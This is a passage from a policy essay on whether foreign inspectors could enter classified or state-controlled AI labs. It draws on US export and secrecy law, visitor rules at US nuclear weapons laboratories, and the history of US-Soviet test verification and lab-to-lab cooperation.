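The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to make companies put the government's orders ahead of other customers'. It also gives the government power to demand information about industry. President Biden used that power in a 2023 executive order that required developers to report any training run above 10^26 computing operations, along with their safety-test results and how they protected the model's weights. Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office.

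Reports like these don't make a company's methods government property, although officials can classify their own analysis of them. An order for a custom military model would give the government more control, since the lab would be making the model for the government. The agency that placed the order would control foreign access to that model, much as it would under a voluntary contract.

In June 2026 the administration used export law instead to compel Anthropic. A Commerce Department letter of 12 June required a licence for any foreign person, anywhere in the world, to use the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the rule covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26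 June Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5.

Under export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by private letter, without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of the June order unprecedented.

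The order's legal basis was disputed. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had said that using software remotely is not an export, and a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. A foreign inspector who wanted to test either model that month would still have needed a licence, even though neither was classified. However, Commerce can grant a licence as quickly as it can require one, and the inspector doesn't need a security clearance to receive it.

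### Part ownership and nationalisation

Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders was also interested in the idea (PYMNTS, *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes*, 2026). In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly suggested that leading AI companies give 5 per cent of their shares to US sovereign funds (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026, citing the Financial Times).

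Shares alone do not give a government ownership of a company's information, and the rights that come with a stake depend more on its terms than its size. A shareholder with 5 per cent has no right to the training methods and no say over who enters the building. The US government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 but did not take a board seat. A Chinese state-backed fund got a board seat with only 1 per cent of ByteDance's main subsidiary in China. A US government stake that included rights to the technology could give officials the proprietary interest they need for classification.

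Full nationalisation would remove the ownership problem for everything in the company's archives, including methods developed years earlier. Officials would still have to decide what to classify, but a government agency would decide whether to admit each foreign visitor, even those who didn't ask to see classified work. The president probably couldn't nationalise the company alone. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills because Congress had not authorised it. The Constitution also requires the government to pay compensation for property it takes.

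### The argument over state control

Leopold Aschenbrenner expected something short of nationalisation. In *The Project*, an essay in *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that a government programme to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He thought it might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or be a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Because they would be working for the government, it could legally classify nearly everything they did there.

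Aschenbrenner insisted that he was mainly predicting government control, not recommending it, but he also gave reasons for wanting it. He worried about Chinese espionage, did not want a chief executive to command what might become the most powerful weapon in the world, and feared that competition would push companies to hurry past safety problems.

The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further in November 2024, recommending a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Congress would give the executive branch long-term authority to sign contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon would use the Defense Production Act to give the necessary supplies its highest priority rating. The plan relied on contracts and compulsion, and did not require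 the government to buy the companies.

*America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, examined what such a project would need to be secure. It warned that data centres were vulnerable to espionage and cheap sabotage, partly because they depend on Chinese components. This supports Aschenbrenner's case for government help, but transferring ownership to the government would not replace those components.

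Others want public ownership because they distrust the owners. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argued that oligarchs should not control something that threatens people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives. Nationalisation would make the companies answer to elected officials. But if those officials treated AI as a weapon, they would probably classify much of the work, which could make it harder for voters to learn what their own labs were doing.

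Adam Thierer rejected both government control and government ownership of AI in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Thierer argued that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management, always in the name of safety, security, jobs or sharing the wealth. This pattern is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it can't show that they are always wrong. Hardly anyone would want nuclear weapons in private hands, and the dispute is largely about whether advanced AI is more like those weapons or the internet.

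The labs were still private companies in December 2026, and officials were getting much of what they wanted through consultation and export letters. That weakens the case for nationalising the labs to control who gets access. It does less to answer Aschenbrenner's worry about espionage, because telling a company whom to exclude doesn't make it any better at catching spies.

### China's secrecy law

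A training method invented by a private Chinese lab could become a state secret while the lab stayed private, because Chinese officials do not face the American ownership test. Under the Law on Guarding State Secrets, which China revised in 2024, the test is whether disclosure could harm the country's security or interests. The law covers science and technology among many other subjects, and the secrecy authorities decide unclear cases. The revision also added protection for "work secrets", official information that is not a state secret but could still do harm if it leaked.

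Foreigners may not know in advance what counts as a state secret. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison for arranging the purchase of a database about Chinese oil wells. His supporters said the authorities had classified the database only after the sale. An American inspector who took notes in a Chinese lab would want written immunity from such prosecution before traveling.

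The law also requires Chinese citizens in posts that involve state secrets to get permission to travel abroad, and the restriction can continue for some time after they leave the job. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported that some employees of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, could not travel freely and that its parent company was holding their passports. If such limits remain, inspectors could interview these researchers only inside China, where the researchers might be afraid to speak openly.

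China's rules do allow exceptions. Under the 2010 version of the secrecy law, an organisation could show state secrets to foreigners if a ministry or provincial government approved and the foreigners signed a confidentiality agreement. China's leaders could use a similar procedure for inspectors if they wanted an agreement enough.

### Whether state control could open the doors

Stronger government power would help inspectors in one respect, because the federal government can sign an agreement that covers every lab and make them all comply. A company can invite inspectors, but it can't make promises for its competitors or for the United States. If Anthropic let a Chinese team count its chips, Beijing would learn nothing about a government project or a rival lab.

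A government can give foreign inspectors access to private facilities without owning them or having contracts with them. A 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors visit private American chemical plants, and if an owner refuses, federal officials can ask a court for a warrant. The plants stay private and their processes don't become government secrets. A similar law for AI labs could open them to inspectors without creating new classified information, which makes it a better model for inspection than nationalisation.

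Congress also gave the president power to refuse any chemical inspection that might threaten national security. A president could easily invoke a similar clause for an AI lab. The more the military relied on the lab's models, the more plausible the refusal would look, and the more China would suspect that the lab was hiding a violation. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, but that would hardly reassure China, which couldn't see the classified file to check the officials' reasons.

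The NSA's knowledge of the labs would help Washington enforce a treaty's rules at home, but a US government review would not satisfy China, which would still want to check some of the facts for itself. Hickok expects very few foreign governments to trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use, and they would have even less reason to trust its word on American compliance with the treaty.

When officials write the classification rules for a lab's government work, they could allow for both secrecy and inspection by classifying the training methods but not the number of chips, the electricity used or the total computing power of each training run. Inspectors could then check compliance with a cap on computing power without seeing the methods. It would be much easier to agree on this before signing the contracts, because afterwards each fact would need clearance from an agency that might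 by then depend on its secrecy.

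## What a foreign visitor meets at a nuclear weapons laboratory

Los Alamos and Sandia, in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore, in California, do the research behind the United States' nuclear weapons. They hold some of the country's most dangerous secrets and still admit foreign visitors. Contractors run all three for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy. A government that wanted visitor rules for a classified-level AI lab would probably start with the rules at these three.

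The U.S. Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), an order approved on 31 March, sets the main rules. It covers only unclassified work. A foreigner needs separate permission, under much stricter laws, to see anything classified.

### A visit to Sandia

Suppose Sandia invites a physicist from a friendly country to spend two days discussing radiation detectors in a building where other people do classified work. The physicist has no American security clearance.

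Sandia has to establish the physicist's nationality, and a passport may not be enough. The department keeps a list of sensitive countries, whose nationals need extra review, and has stricter categories for "countries of risk" and state sponsors of terrorism. A person can count as a national of a country of risk by birth, citizenship or employment, and someone with ties to several countries is subject to the strictest rules that apply. A Canadian who works for a university in a country of risk therefore goes through the checks for that country, though an American with a second passport is exempt.

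A Sandia employee who is a US citizen then files the request, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Uncleared Foreign Nationals*. The request explains what the physicist will see, where and when, and how the visit helps the department's work. It also flags "sensitive subjects", unclassified topics that export law or other rules protect. Some radiation detectors would qualify. The physicist may have to supply a CV that covers the past ten years without gaps, and risks prosecution for lying in it.

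The department then runs an indices check, asking other US agencies whether they hold anything on the physicist, such as a criminal record or evidence of espionage. This will catch a spy only if one of those agencies already has information on them. A local counterintelligence officer also advises on the request.

The head of the department's field office decides whether to approve a visit, or delegates the decision to the laboratory's director. Only a US citizen can give approval. If the field office wants to go ahead despite the counterintelligence officer's assessment, the dispute goes to headquarters, so a laboratory that wants a collaboration can't overrule its own security staff.

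Sandia also needs an approved security plan for the visit, which lists the buildings the physicist may enter and names the hosts and escorts. The host is responsible for the physicist's conduct and must know enough about the work to understand what the guest is doing, since someone who couldn't follow the physics might not notice a question that went too far. The order also requires laboratories to limit how many foreigners one person hosts.

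On the day, the physicist shows an original passport at the badge office and receives a badge that is valid only at Sandia. The main site is inside Kirtland Air Force Base, so the Air Force does its own vetting too. Sandia National Laboratories' *Who and What Can Go Where?* (2023) describes the zones beyond the badge office:

- A General Access Area has the lightest security, and the public can enter parts of it.
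- A Property Protection Area requires a badge but not a clearance.
- A Limited Area requires a clearance or an escort.
- A Vault-Type Room requires an escort even for cleared staff, unless they are on its access list.

The detector meeting is in a Limited Area, so an escort stays with the physicist throughout. Sandia National Laboratories' *SNL Visitor "Pre-Visit" Security Checklist* (2026) bars visitors, including those with clearances from other government agencies, from bringing in phones, smartwatches, earbuds and fitness trackers. Medical devices need advance approval. Sandia's 2023 guide allows a few simple personal electronics, including calculators and basic garage door openers, but no other personal devices that can record or transmit. This would normally rule out an inspector's own measuring instrument.

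The order has no general rule for examining a visitor's notes or equipment on the way out, so an inspection agreement would have to include one. After a visit, the checks are mostly on the Americans. The laboratory must record the dates of the visit within 15 days, and counterintelligence officers debrief hosts and escorts, which can reveal what the visitor kept asking about.

### The ban on citizens of four countries

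A Chinese physicist would not normally be admitted to the non-public areas of a US nuclear weapons laboratory, because since 15 April 2025 the laboratories have had to keep out citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Congress put this ban in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, as Ambrose (2024) reported in *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries*. Marco Rubio, then vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed a broader ban covering all the Department of Energy's national laboratories, but Congress did not adopt it. The department had told the American Institute of Physics that the broader ban would have a "significant impact" on the laboratories.

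The ban is now in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on Access to National Security Laboratories by Foreign Visitors*, where Congress moved it in December 2025. It does not apply to people with US citizenship or green cards, to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), or to people exchanging information on nonproliferation or counterterrorism under a binding international agreement. The energy secretary, acting through the head of the NNSA, can waive it for anyone else, but must certify to Congress at least 30 days before the visit that:

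- the visit is in the national security interest of the United States;
- the visitor will see no classified information or Restricted Data, the special category for nuclear weapons secrets;
- the department has consulted other agencies about reducing the risks;
- the background review found no previously unreported ties to the military or intelligence services of a barred country.

The last condition penalises hiding ties more than having them. A professor who had hidden an old army post could not qualify, even though a Chinese colonel who declared his rank still could. The second condition matters more for inspections, because an inspector who enters the building on a waiver still can't see anything classified there.

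The ban applies to facilities that directly support the NNSA's work. Congress's explanatory statement allowed laboratories to divide mixed-use facilities such as Livermore's National Ignition Facility, where scientists do both weapons research and basic science.

The GATE Act, a bill from Representative Pat Harrigan and Senator Tom Cotton, would add Cuba to the four countries and extend the ban to all 17 national laboratories. The Washington Free Beacon reported that the department would have to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days. Harrigan's office has published a House text dated July 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2026).

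### The law on Restricted Data

A visitor with the department's approval still needs a separate legal basis to see Restricted Data. Section 141 of the Atomic Energy Act, titled *Policy of Commission* in the U.S. Code, bars exchanges of Restricted Data with other nations except as section 144 allows. The bar lasts until an international arrangement has established effective safeguards against the destructive use of atomic energy.

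A treaty could override section 141. Section 121 of the Act, titled *Effect of international arrangements* in the U.S. Code, suspends any part of the Act that conflicts with a later international arrangement, for as long as the conflict lasts. The Act defines such an arrangement as a treaty or an agreement approved by Congress, so a president can't make one alone.

Without such a treaty, section 144 of the U.S. Atomic Energy Act governs what cooperation is allowed. Section 144(a) covers civilian subjects such as power reactors and excludes weapon design. Section 144(b) lets the Pentagon share what allies need for joint defence planning. Section 144(c) allows exchanges about weapon design with a country that has already made substantial progress on its own weapons and contributes to mutual defence, which is how Britain qualifies.

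In 1994 Congress added section 144(d) to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The section allows the president to authorise the release of Restricted Data to another country when it is needed for "the verification of a treaty", or to help control and account for nuclear weapons and materials. The president must first determine that the release will promote the security of both countries and will not create an unreasonable risk. In principle, a rival can therefore receive nuclear secrets under American law if both sides need them to check a treaty.

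All four kinds of cooperation require an agreement under section 123. For treaty verification, the energy secretary submits the text to the president, or the defence secretary does if the Pentagon will carry out the agreement. The text must include the other country's guarantee that it will not pass the data to anyone unauthorised. The president approves the agreement in writing and sends it to the foreign affairs and armed services committees of both houses of Congress. It can take effect after 60 days of continuous session unless Congress enacts a joint resolution against it. The president could veto that resolution, so opponents would probably need two-thirds of both houses.

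The agreement permits cooperation but does not guarantee it (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Negotiators may also fail to reach an agreement. In the *Joint Statement on the Transparency and Irreversibility* of May 1995, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin promised to conclude an agreement for cooperation quickly, so that their countries could exchange data about their nuclear stockpiles. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Russia did not follow through, and the two sides made no progress on the agreement. American and Russian scientists did visit each other's weapons sites between 1988 and 2014, mostly by keeping to unclassified subjects.

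IAEA inspectors are exempt from both the department's order and the four-country ban, but other laws keep them away from weapons secrets. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition on international inspections of Department of Energy facilities* bars the energy secretary from letting them into a weapons laboratory before certifying to Congress that the inspection will reveal no Restricted Data. The United States has also accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access than its ordinary inspections do. But a 2006 law excludes every Energy or Defense Department site of "direct national security significance" from inspection under the protocol. U.S. officials must accompany inspectors at all times at the sites they can visit under it.

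### Uncleared visitors in a SCIF

A SCIF's staff treat an uncleared foreign inspector much like an uncleared electrician. They check the visitor's identity, record the visit and enforce the usual ban on electronic devices. An escort with the right clearance stays close by. Before the visitor enters, staff put away classified papers, blank their screens and stop discussing secret work, and many SCIFs switch on a flashing light as a reminder. An inspector touring an AI lab under these rules could count the desks and perhaps the computers, but would learn little about how the computers were being used.

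Close allies can get much more access. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) devotes a chapter to placing "Second Party" officers, from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, inside American SCIFs. Some work as members of US teams and others represent their own governments. Both groups need an agreement between their government and the United States to get in.

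### Russia's closed cities

Russia's two main weapons laboratories are in Sarov and Snezhinsk, closed cities that are entirely fenced off. Guards check permits at the perimeter, and even residents' relatives need permission to visit. Foreigners need approval from Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, and from the FSB, the security service. American teams that worked in these cities in the 1990s and 2000s usually had to send their details about 45 days ahead, and Russian escorts accompanied them. Unlike visitors to Sandia, who can spend the evening unescorted in Albuquerque, visitors who stay overnight in Sarov remain inside the restricted zone.

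The rules at Russian warhead storage sites were stricter. William Moon, who worked on the Pentagon's Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, told RFE/RL that his team rode for three hours or more in vans with blacked-out windows. They could carry nothing metallic, and the Russians took Moon's boots because the toes contained metal.

Access could be lost just as easily on the American side. Moon recalled that members of a Russian delegation to a US base swapped personal passes among themselves, for no obvious reason. Marine guards drew their weapons and surrounded them. The base commander was furious, and the programme could no longer invite Russian delegations to US facilities.

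### What a president could change without Congress

A president who wanted to admit foreign inspectors under a new treaty could remove some, but not all, of the American barriers by executive action.

| Barrier | Who can lift it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Escorts, zones, device bans and visit paperwork | Energy Department | Other laws still apply |
| SCIF visitor rules | Intelligence officials | Classified information still needs its own approval for release |
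| Ban on citizens of four countries | Energy secretary, through the NNSA | Notice to Congress, and nothing classified |
| Secrecy of a particular nuclear fact | Energy Department, jointly with the Pentagon if the fact mainly concerns military use | Anyone can then publish it |
| Ban on giving Restricted Data to a treaty partner | President, through an agreement for cooperation | Congress can block the agreement |
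| Exclusion of key sites from the Additional Protocol | Congress | The law has no waiver |

Declassifying a fact is quicker than reaching an agreement for cooperation, but it reveals the fact to every country instead of one. It is therefore much better suited to totals, such as the number of warheads in storage, than to design details that could help someone build a bomb.

A president could release an AI lab's training methods more easily than Restricted Data, a category that does not cover them. If officials had classified the methods under an executive order, the president could authorise their disclosure to a foreign government without an agreement for cooperation. That would change if the lab trained a model on nuclear weapons data, or if Congress created an equivalent of Restricted Data for AI. Such a law would need its own exception for treaty verification if Congress wanted inspections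 to remain possible.

### How long approval takes

An agreement for cooperation can take years. The 60-day congressional review pauses when either house recesses for more than three days, and it starts again from zero if Congress adjourns for good before the period ends. When President Bush submitted a civil nuclear agreement with Russia in 2008, the Congressional Research Service (2008) calculated that it could take effect as early as 11 August if both houses held brief formal sessions during their recesses, but that the review might otherwise have to start over in January 2009. Bush withdrew the agreement that September, after Russia's war with Georgia. President Obama resubmitted it in 2010, and it took effect in January 2011, about 32 months after Bush first sent it to Congress.

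Individual visits take weeks to arrange. Sandia asks for between 5 and 60 days' notice, depending on the visitor's citizenship and the access requested, and at least 30 days if the visitor needs to enter the air base. The department recommends allowing 45 days for an indices check, although Congress has said the check should take no more than 15. In exceptional circumstances, officials can replace the check with a quicker counterintelligence consultation.

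A Chinese inspector would wait longer, because the energy secretary can't certify the result of the background review until it is finished. If the review took 45 days, the 30 days' notice to Congress would bring the total to at least 75. Even with a 15-day review, the inspector would wait 45 days, which would give a lab plenty of time to hide a violation. Governments could shorten the wait by exchanging lists of inspectors in advance, since an indices check stays valid for two years. But the 30 days' notice would still apply unless the visit qualified for the nonproliferation exception or Congress changed the law.

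## How American and Russian weapons scientists entered each other's sites

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists together measured two underground nuclear explosions, one in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan. Each team set up instruments at the other's test site, close to a bomb whose design it had no right to know. A foreign inspector in a classified-level AI lab would be in much the same position. The two countries' bomb designers also met through the experiment, and within four years they were touring each other's laboratories.

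### A limit that was hard to check from a distance

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1974, banned underground nuclear tests with a yield (the energy an explosion releases) above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty did not enter into force until 1990, but both countries said they would respect the limit in the meantime.

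American officials had to judge the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves recorded at stations outside the Soviet Union, often thousands of kilometres away. The State Department put the uncertainty of these estimates at a factor of two for tests near the 150-kiloton limit. Lamb (1988) explained in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* that a 150-kiloton explosion would therefore produce an estimate between 75 and 300 kilotons 95 times out of 100. A test estimated at 200 kilotons might have been legal. A 300-kiloton test had one chance in 40 of appearing legal, but two such tests had only one chance in 1,600 of both appearing legal. A country that cheated on that scale would therefore probably have been caught after a few tests.

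Each side still accused the other of cheating. About 160 such claims were on file in Geneva, according to *Side-by-Side as Equals* (*Los Alamos Science*, 1996), a round table of Los Alamos staff, many of whom had worked with the Russians. The dispute was partly about how much uncertainty Washington would accept. Earlier administrations had considered distant seismology good enough, but Reagan's did not. His administration said the Soviets had probably broken the limit, although statistical studies of their tests found a pattern consistent with compliance. The latest seismic methods had cut the uncertainty to a factor of 1.5 or 1.6, and Lamb expected it to fall to 1.3 if scientists could calibrate the methods at the Soviet site.

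### The cable in the next hole

In 1984 Reagan proposed that the two countries measure yields at the test site itself with a method called CORRTEX, which American scientists had first used on a nuclear test in 1976. Scientists drill a second hole near the one that holds the bomb and lower a long electrical cable into it. Equipment at the surface sends pulses down the cable and times the echoes from the far end. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes more and more of the cable, so the echoes come back sooner and sooner. The timings show the speed of the shock wave, which is higher for a bigger bomb.

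Lamb gives a simplified formula for the speed of the shock wave, *D*, at a distance *R* from the bomb:

*D* = *A* × (1 + (*T*/*R*)^1.5)

*A* is a speed that depends on the rock. *T* is a distance that depends on the rock and the yield, and it doubles when the yield rises eightfold. In granite, *A* is 2.8 kilometres per second, and *T* is about 20 metres for a 150-kiloton explosion. The shock wave from that explosion would therefore travel at 5.6 kilometres per second when it was 20 metres from the bomb. At the same distance, its speed would be about 4.8 kilometres per second for a 75-kiloton explosion and about 6.8 for a 300-kiloton one. The cable can detect these differences.

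The yield estimate also depends strongly on the rock. In wet tuff, a softer volcanic rock, the same formula gives a 150-kiloton explosion a speed of about 5.1 kilometres per second at 20 metres. Scientists who wrongly assumed the rock was granite would put the yield at only about 100 kilotons. Both sides therefore had to study rock from the point of the explosion.

CORRTEX is more intrusive than seismology because the measuring team has to come to the site. Scientists could also have measured yield by radiochemistry, analysing what the nuclear reactions leave behind. But a precise result may require some knowledge of the bomb's design, and the analysis can reveal how well the bomb performed. Lamb notes that governments don't usually consider radiochemistry for monitoring treaties. With CORRTEX, the visitors measured the bomb's effect on the surrounding rock and didn't need to study how the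 bomb worked.

### The visits and the two explosions

Talks began in Geneva in 1986. The Soviets wanted to use seismology and the Americans wanted CORRTEX. Don Eilers of Los Alamos recalled several two-week sessions in which the delegations did little more than look at each other across the table. In September 1987 the US secretary of state and the Soviet foreign minister proposed full negotiations on a joint trial, and the two countries arranged for delegations to see the test sites first.

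In January 1988, a group of 20 flew to Semipalatinsk and became the first Americans to visit a Soviet test site. Armed guards surrounded their hotel and let them walk only a few hundred feet, to the river and along its bank. On the first night the guards stopped them about 50 yards short of the agreed boundary, and the head of the American delegation had to settle the matter with the Soviet general who commanded the site. The hosts explained how they drilled their test holes and showed the visitors where they would live and work.

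Soviet scientists went to Nevada later that month. The ten-foot drill bits impressed them, because at their own site they could drill holes only three feet wide. The tour was about practical arrangements, but it also taught them something about what the Americans could do.

The hosts' more serious worry was that a sensing cable near a nuclear device can also pick up signals that reveal how the device performed. The agreement for the experiment, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in Moscow in May, therefore limited the bandwidth of the recording instruments, which determines how fast a signal they can capture. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team, shipped two oscilloscopes to Nevada that exceeded the limit and could have recorded classified data. Eilers thought Mikhailov only wanted to show off good Soviet technology. But a host can't count on harmless motives, and would be wise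 to examine the visitors' equipment as well as agree on what it may do.

The American explosion, Kearsarge, took place in August. Siegfried Hecker, then the director of Los Alamos, told Phippen (2020), in *Doomed to Cooperate*, that his laboratory had picked a bomb with a yield very close to 150 kilotons. In the control room, with the Soviets sitting opposite, Hecker worried that it might go off at 200 kilotons. A failure to explode would have been even worse, because the Soviets might then have doubted the whole American arsenal. The bomb worked, and the two teams' measurements agreed well when they exchanged them several weeks later.

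They got similar agreement from Shagan, the Soviet explosion of 14 September. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated from seismic waves alone that Shagan had a yield of 113 kilotons. Scientists could now compare such estimates with a measurement made beside the bomb. Lamb had said this kind of calibration would make distant seismology more accurate, so a single visit could improve later readings from abroad.

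The experiment showed that the method worked, but not whether either side had cheated before, because each host chose its own bomb and knew in advance that the visitors would measure it.

Negotiators then spent nearly two more years on the details. The hosts disliked having to announce a test well in advance and have foreigners present. Scientists from both countries designed "anti-intrusiveness devices," which stopped the visitors' cables from picking up classified signals. These devices resembled the information barriers that arms inspectors developed later. Mikhailov, by then a deputy minister, spent three days in October 1990 negotiating the devices' technical details in person.

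The US Senate had unanimously consented to ratification that September, as van der Vink and Paine record, and the treaty entered into force in December. Its verification protocol provides for measurements like CORRTEX for planned tests above 50 kilotons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017). Visiting scientists measured an American test called Junction under these rules in 1992, the year the United States stopped testing.

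### From conferences to closed cities

American and Soviet weapons scientists had known of each other for decades through published papers. Max Fowler of Los Alamos first saw Alexander Pavlovskii's name in 1965, on four abstracts for a conference about extremely strong magnetic fields. The Soviet authorities did not let Pavlovskii attend. The abstracts listed him at a civilian institute in Moscow, but he worked in Sarov, the closed city where the Soviets had designed their first atomic bomb. The two men met at a conference in 1982 and became friends even though, as Fowler put it, each was trying to get information from the other.

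Their shared field was pulsed power, the storage of energy and its release in a very short burst. Pavlovskii's generators used high explosives to squeeze a magnetic field and make it far stronger. In the early 1980s, at the request of the US Air Force, Los Alamos spent almost $300,000 copying one from published descriptions. Pavlovskii later asked why the Americans hadn't ordered one instead. In 1989 he wrote to Fowler offering to work together, but Los Alamos had no way to reply.

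The treaty talks gave the scientists a reason to meet regularly. In August 1990 one of the Soviet negotiators invited four Americans to Snezhinsk, the second weapons laboratory, and in October Mikhailov took an American delegation to Sarov for a day. Hecker asked Washington to approve real cooperation but got little response until the Soviet Union began to collapse. President George H. W. Bush then feared that unpaid Soviet bomb designers might sell their knowledge to countries such as Iran and Iraq. At a retreat in December 1991, the energy secretary, James Watkins, asked the American laboratory directors how to keep those scientists at home, and Hecker suggested going to ask the Russian directors.

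In February 1992 the directors of the two Russian laboratories visited Los Alamos and Livermore. Two weeks later Hecker flew to Sarov with the director of Livermore and four colleagues. According to Hecker (2017), the scientists then drafted a list of joint projects in Snezhinsk, which included the safety of nuclear arsenals and the security of warheads during dismantlement. He heard that National Security Council staff declared that the list did not exist and threw it in the waste-paper basket. Watkins approved only joint work in fundamental science.

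This began lab-to-lab cooperation, in which the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together directly. They started with pulsed power because it was unclassified and both sides were good at it. Even so, when Pavlovskii handed over a long list of possible subjects in May 1992, Steve Younger of Los Alamos crossed out large parts of it as too sensitive or plainly classified.

The first contracts, signed in October 1992, were small. Los Alamos paid $100,000 to test a large generator at Sarov and another $100,000 for five of Pavlovskii's generators, which the Russians would bring to New Mexico. The money came from the laboratory's own research budget, since the Energy Department offered none. Los Alamos paid only when the Russians delivered the work, so critics in Washington could not complain that it was paying in advance. It did not try to trace how Sarov spent the money. From 1994, a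 master contract covered the legal terms for new projects, so the laboratories could start each one with a two-page order.

The scientists needed permission from both governments for each stage. In May 1992 the American laboratories agreed with the Energy and State Departments to brief Washington on everything they did. The Russian laboratory directors relied on the support of Mikhailov, who was now the minister of atomic energy.

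Once visitors were inside, their hosts watched them closely. In August 1993 the Russians took several Americans to see the big generator in one of the most secure parts of Sarov, behind so many fences that Younger lost count. Large technicians stood in a ring around the guests and bumped into anyone who strayed as much as 20 feet from the machine. When one American stood on a chair to see the top, a technician cheerfully lifted him up for a better view. The Americans could examine the generator, which the Russians had agreed to show them, but nothing else. The first joint experiment took place there the next month, and in October Russian scientists worked inside the fence at Los Alamos.

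Hecker later edited *Doomed to Cooperate*, a two-volume history published in 2016, in which more than 100 participants describe this work. In its epilogue, he writes that cooperation did not compromise either side's national security information. That is plausible, since the laboratories kept to agreed subjects and watched their guests. But Hecker ran one of the laboratories, and a successful spy would have tried to leave no sign of a loss. American exchanges with Chinese weapons scientists ended amid accusations of espionage. Open knowledge also flowed mostly one way, according to the Los Alamos round table. Hugh Casey said there that the Russian exchanges were the only ones in his experience in which most of the technical information came into the United States.

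### Why the scientists moved faster than their governments

By 1992 the more urgent problem was Russia's plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the materials used to make nuclear bombs. The Soviet system had protected them with closed borders, fences and fear of punishment. Officials kept many paper records but had not designed them for taking inventory, and staff at some sites did not know exactly how much material they had.

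Congress had set aside $400 million a year to help, under a law named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. But work on materials security made little progress. The Pentagon wanted to spend the money in the United States, so it would not pay Russian workers or buy Russian equipment. The Russians would not admit to foreign officials that they had a problem, and several of their agencies disagreed about who was in charge. At the end of 1993 the governments suspended work on a large storage facility after more than a year of meetings.

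The same few scientists had attended many of those meetings. Mark Mullen and Ron Augustson of Los Alamos had spent nearly two years discussing the storage facility with three colleagues from Sarov, and Mullen had sketched a computerised inventory system for them on a napkin. By 1994 they had a design in mind and needed only permission and money.

In April Charles Curtis, a new under secretary of energy whom Congress had just criticised over reports of nuclear theft, told Hecker to go ahead and promised to find $2 million. Younger telephoned Radi Il'kaev at Sarov, and after a weekend of calls the Russian side agreed. Hecker signed the first contracts at Sarov that June. On the same visit he asked Sarov's director, Vladimir Belugin, how he knew that nobody was carrying plutonium out in a lunchbox. Belugin said it couldn't happen because the punishment would be severe. Hecker kept asking, and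 Belugin finally conceded, "It's a problem." Hecker had first raised the subject more than two years earlier.

By January 1995 Sarov had a working demonstration of the new system, with roughly half the equipment from the United States and half from Russia. Within two years the laboratories' programme had grown from one Russian institute to eight. The government programme, which the Energy Department took over from the Pentagon, began paying Russians and buying Russian equipment, as the laboratories did.

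The scientists in the round table naturally credit trust with overcoming bureaucracy. Joe Pilat, a participant, said the Russian bureaucracy was at least as responsible for the deadlock as the American one. Hecker also said the Nunn-Lugar law gave the laboratories political cover, without which critics would have accused them of making foreign policy. The laboratories could move fast because their contracts were small and their governments had already agreed on the goal.

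The Russians also preferred to deal with the United States alone. In 1992 Hecker urged Sarov to join a science centre funded by the United States, Europe and Japan. Sarov's leaders resisted, saying that as the work came closer to sensitive subjects, they would share with the Americans but not with a wider group of countries. They later accepted the centre's money. Their initial resistance suggests that a host may find international inspectors at least as threatening as a rival's, because an international team could pass what it learns to many more governments.

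### The buildings the Americans never entered

From 1995 the US Energy Department ran a large programme to install better locks, alarms and inventory systems across Russia. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reported in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001) that the department had found 252 buildings that needed work, and that the Russians would not let American project teams into 104 of them.

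| Type of site | Buildings needing work | Closed to Americans |
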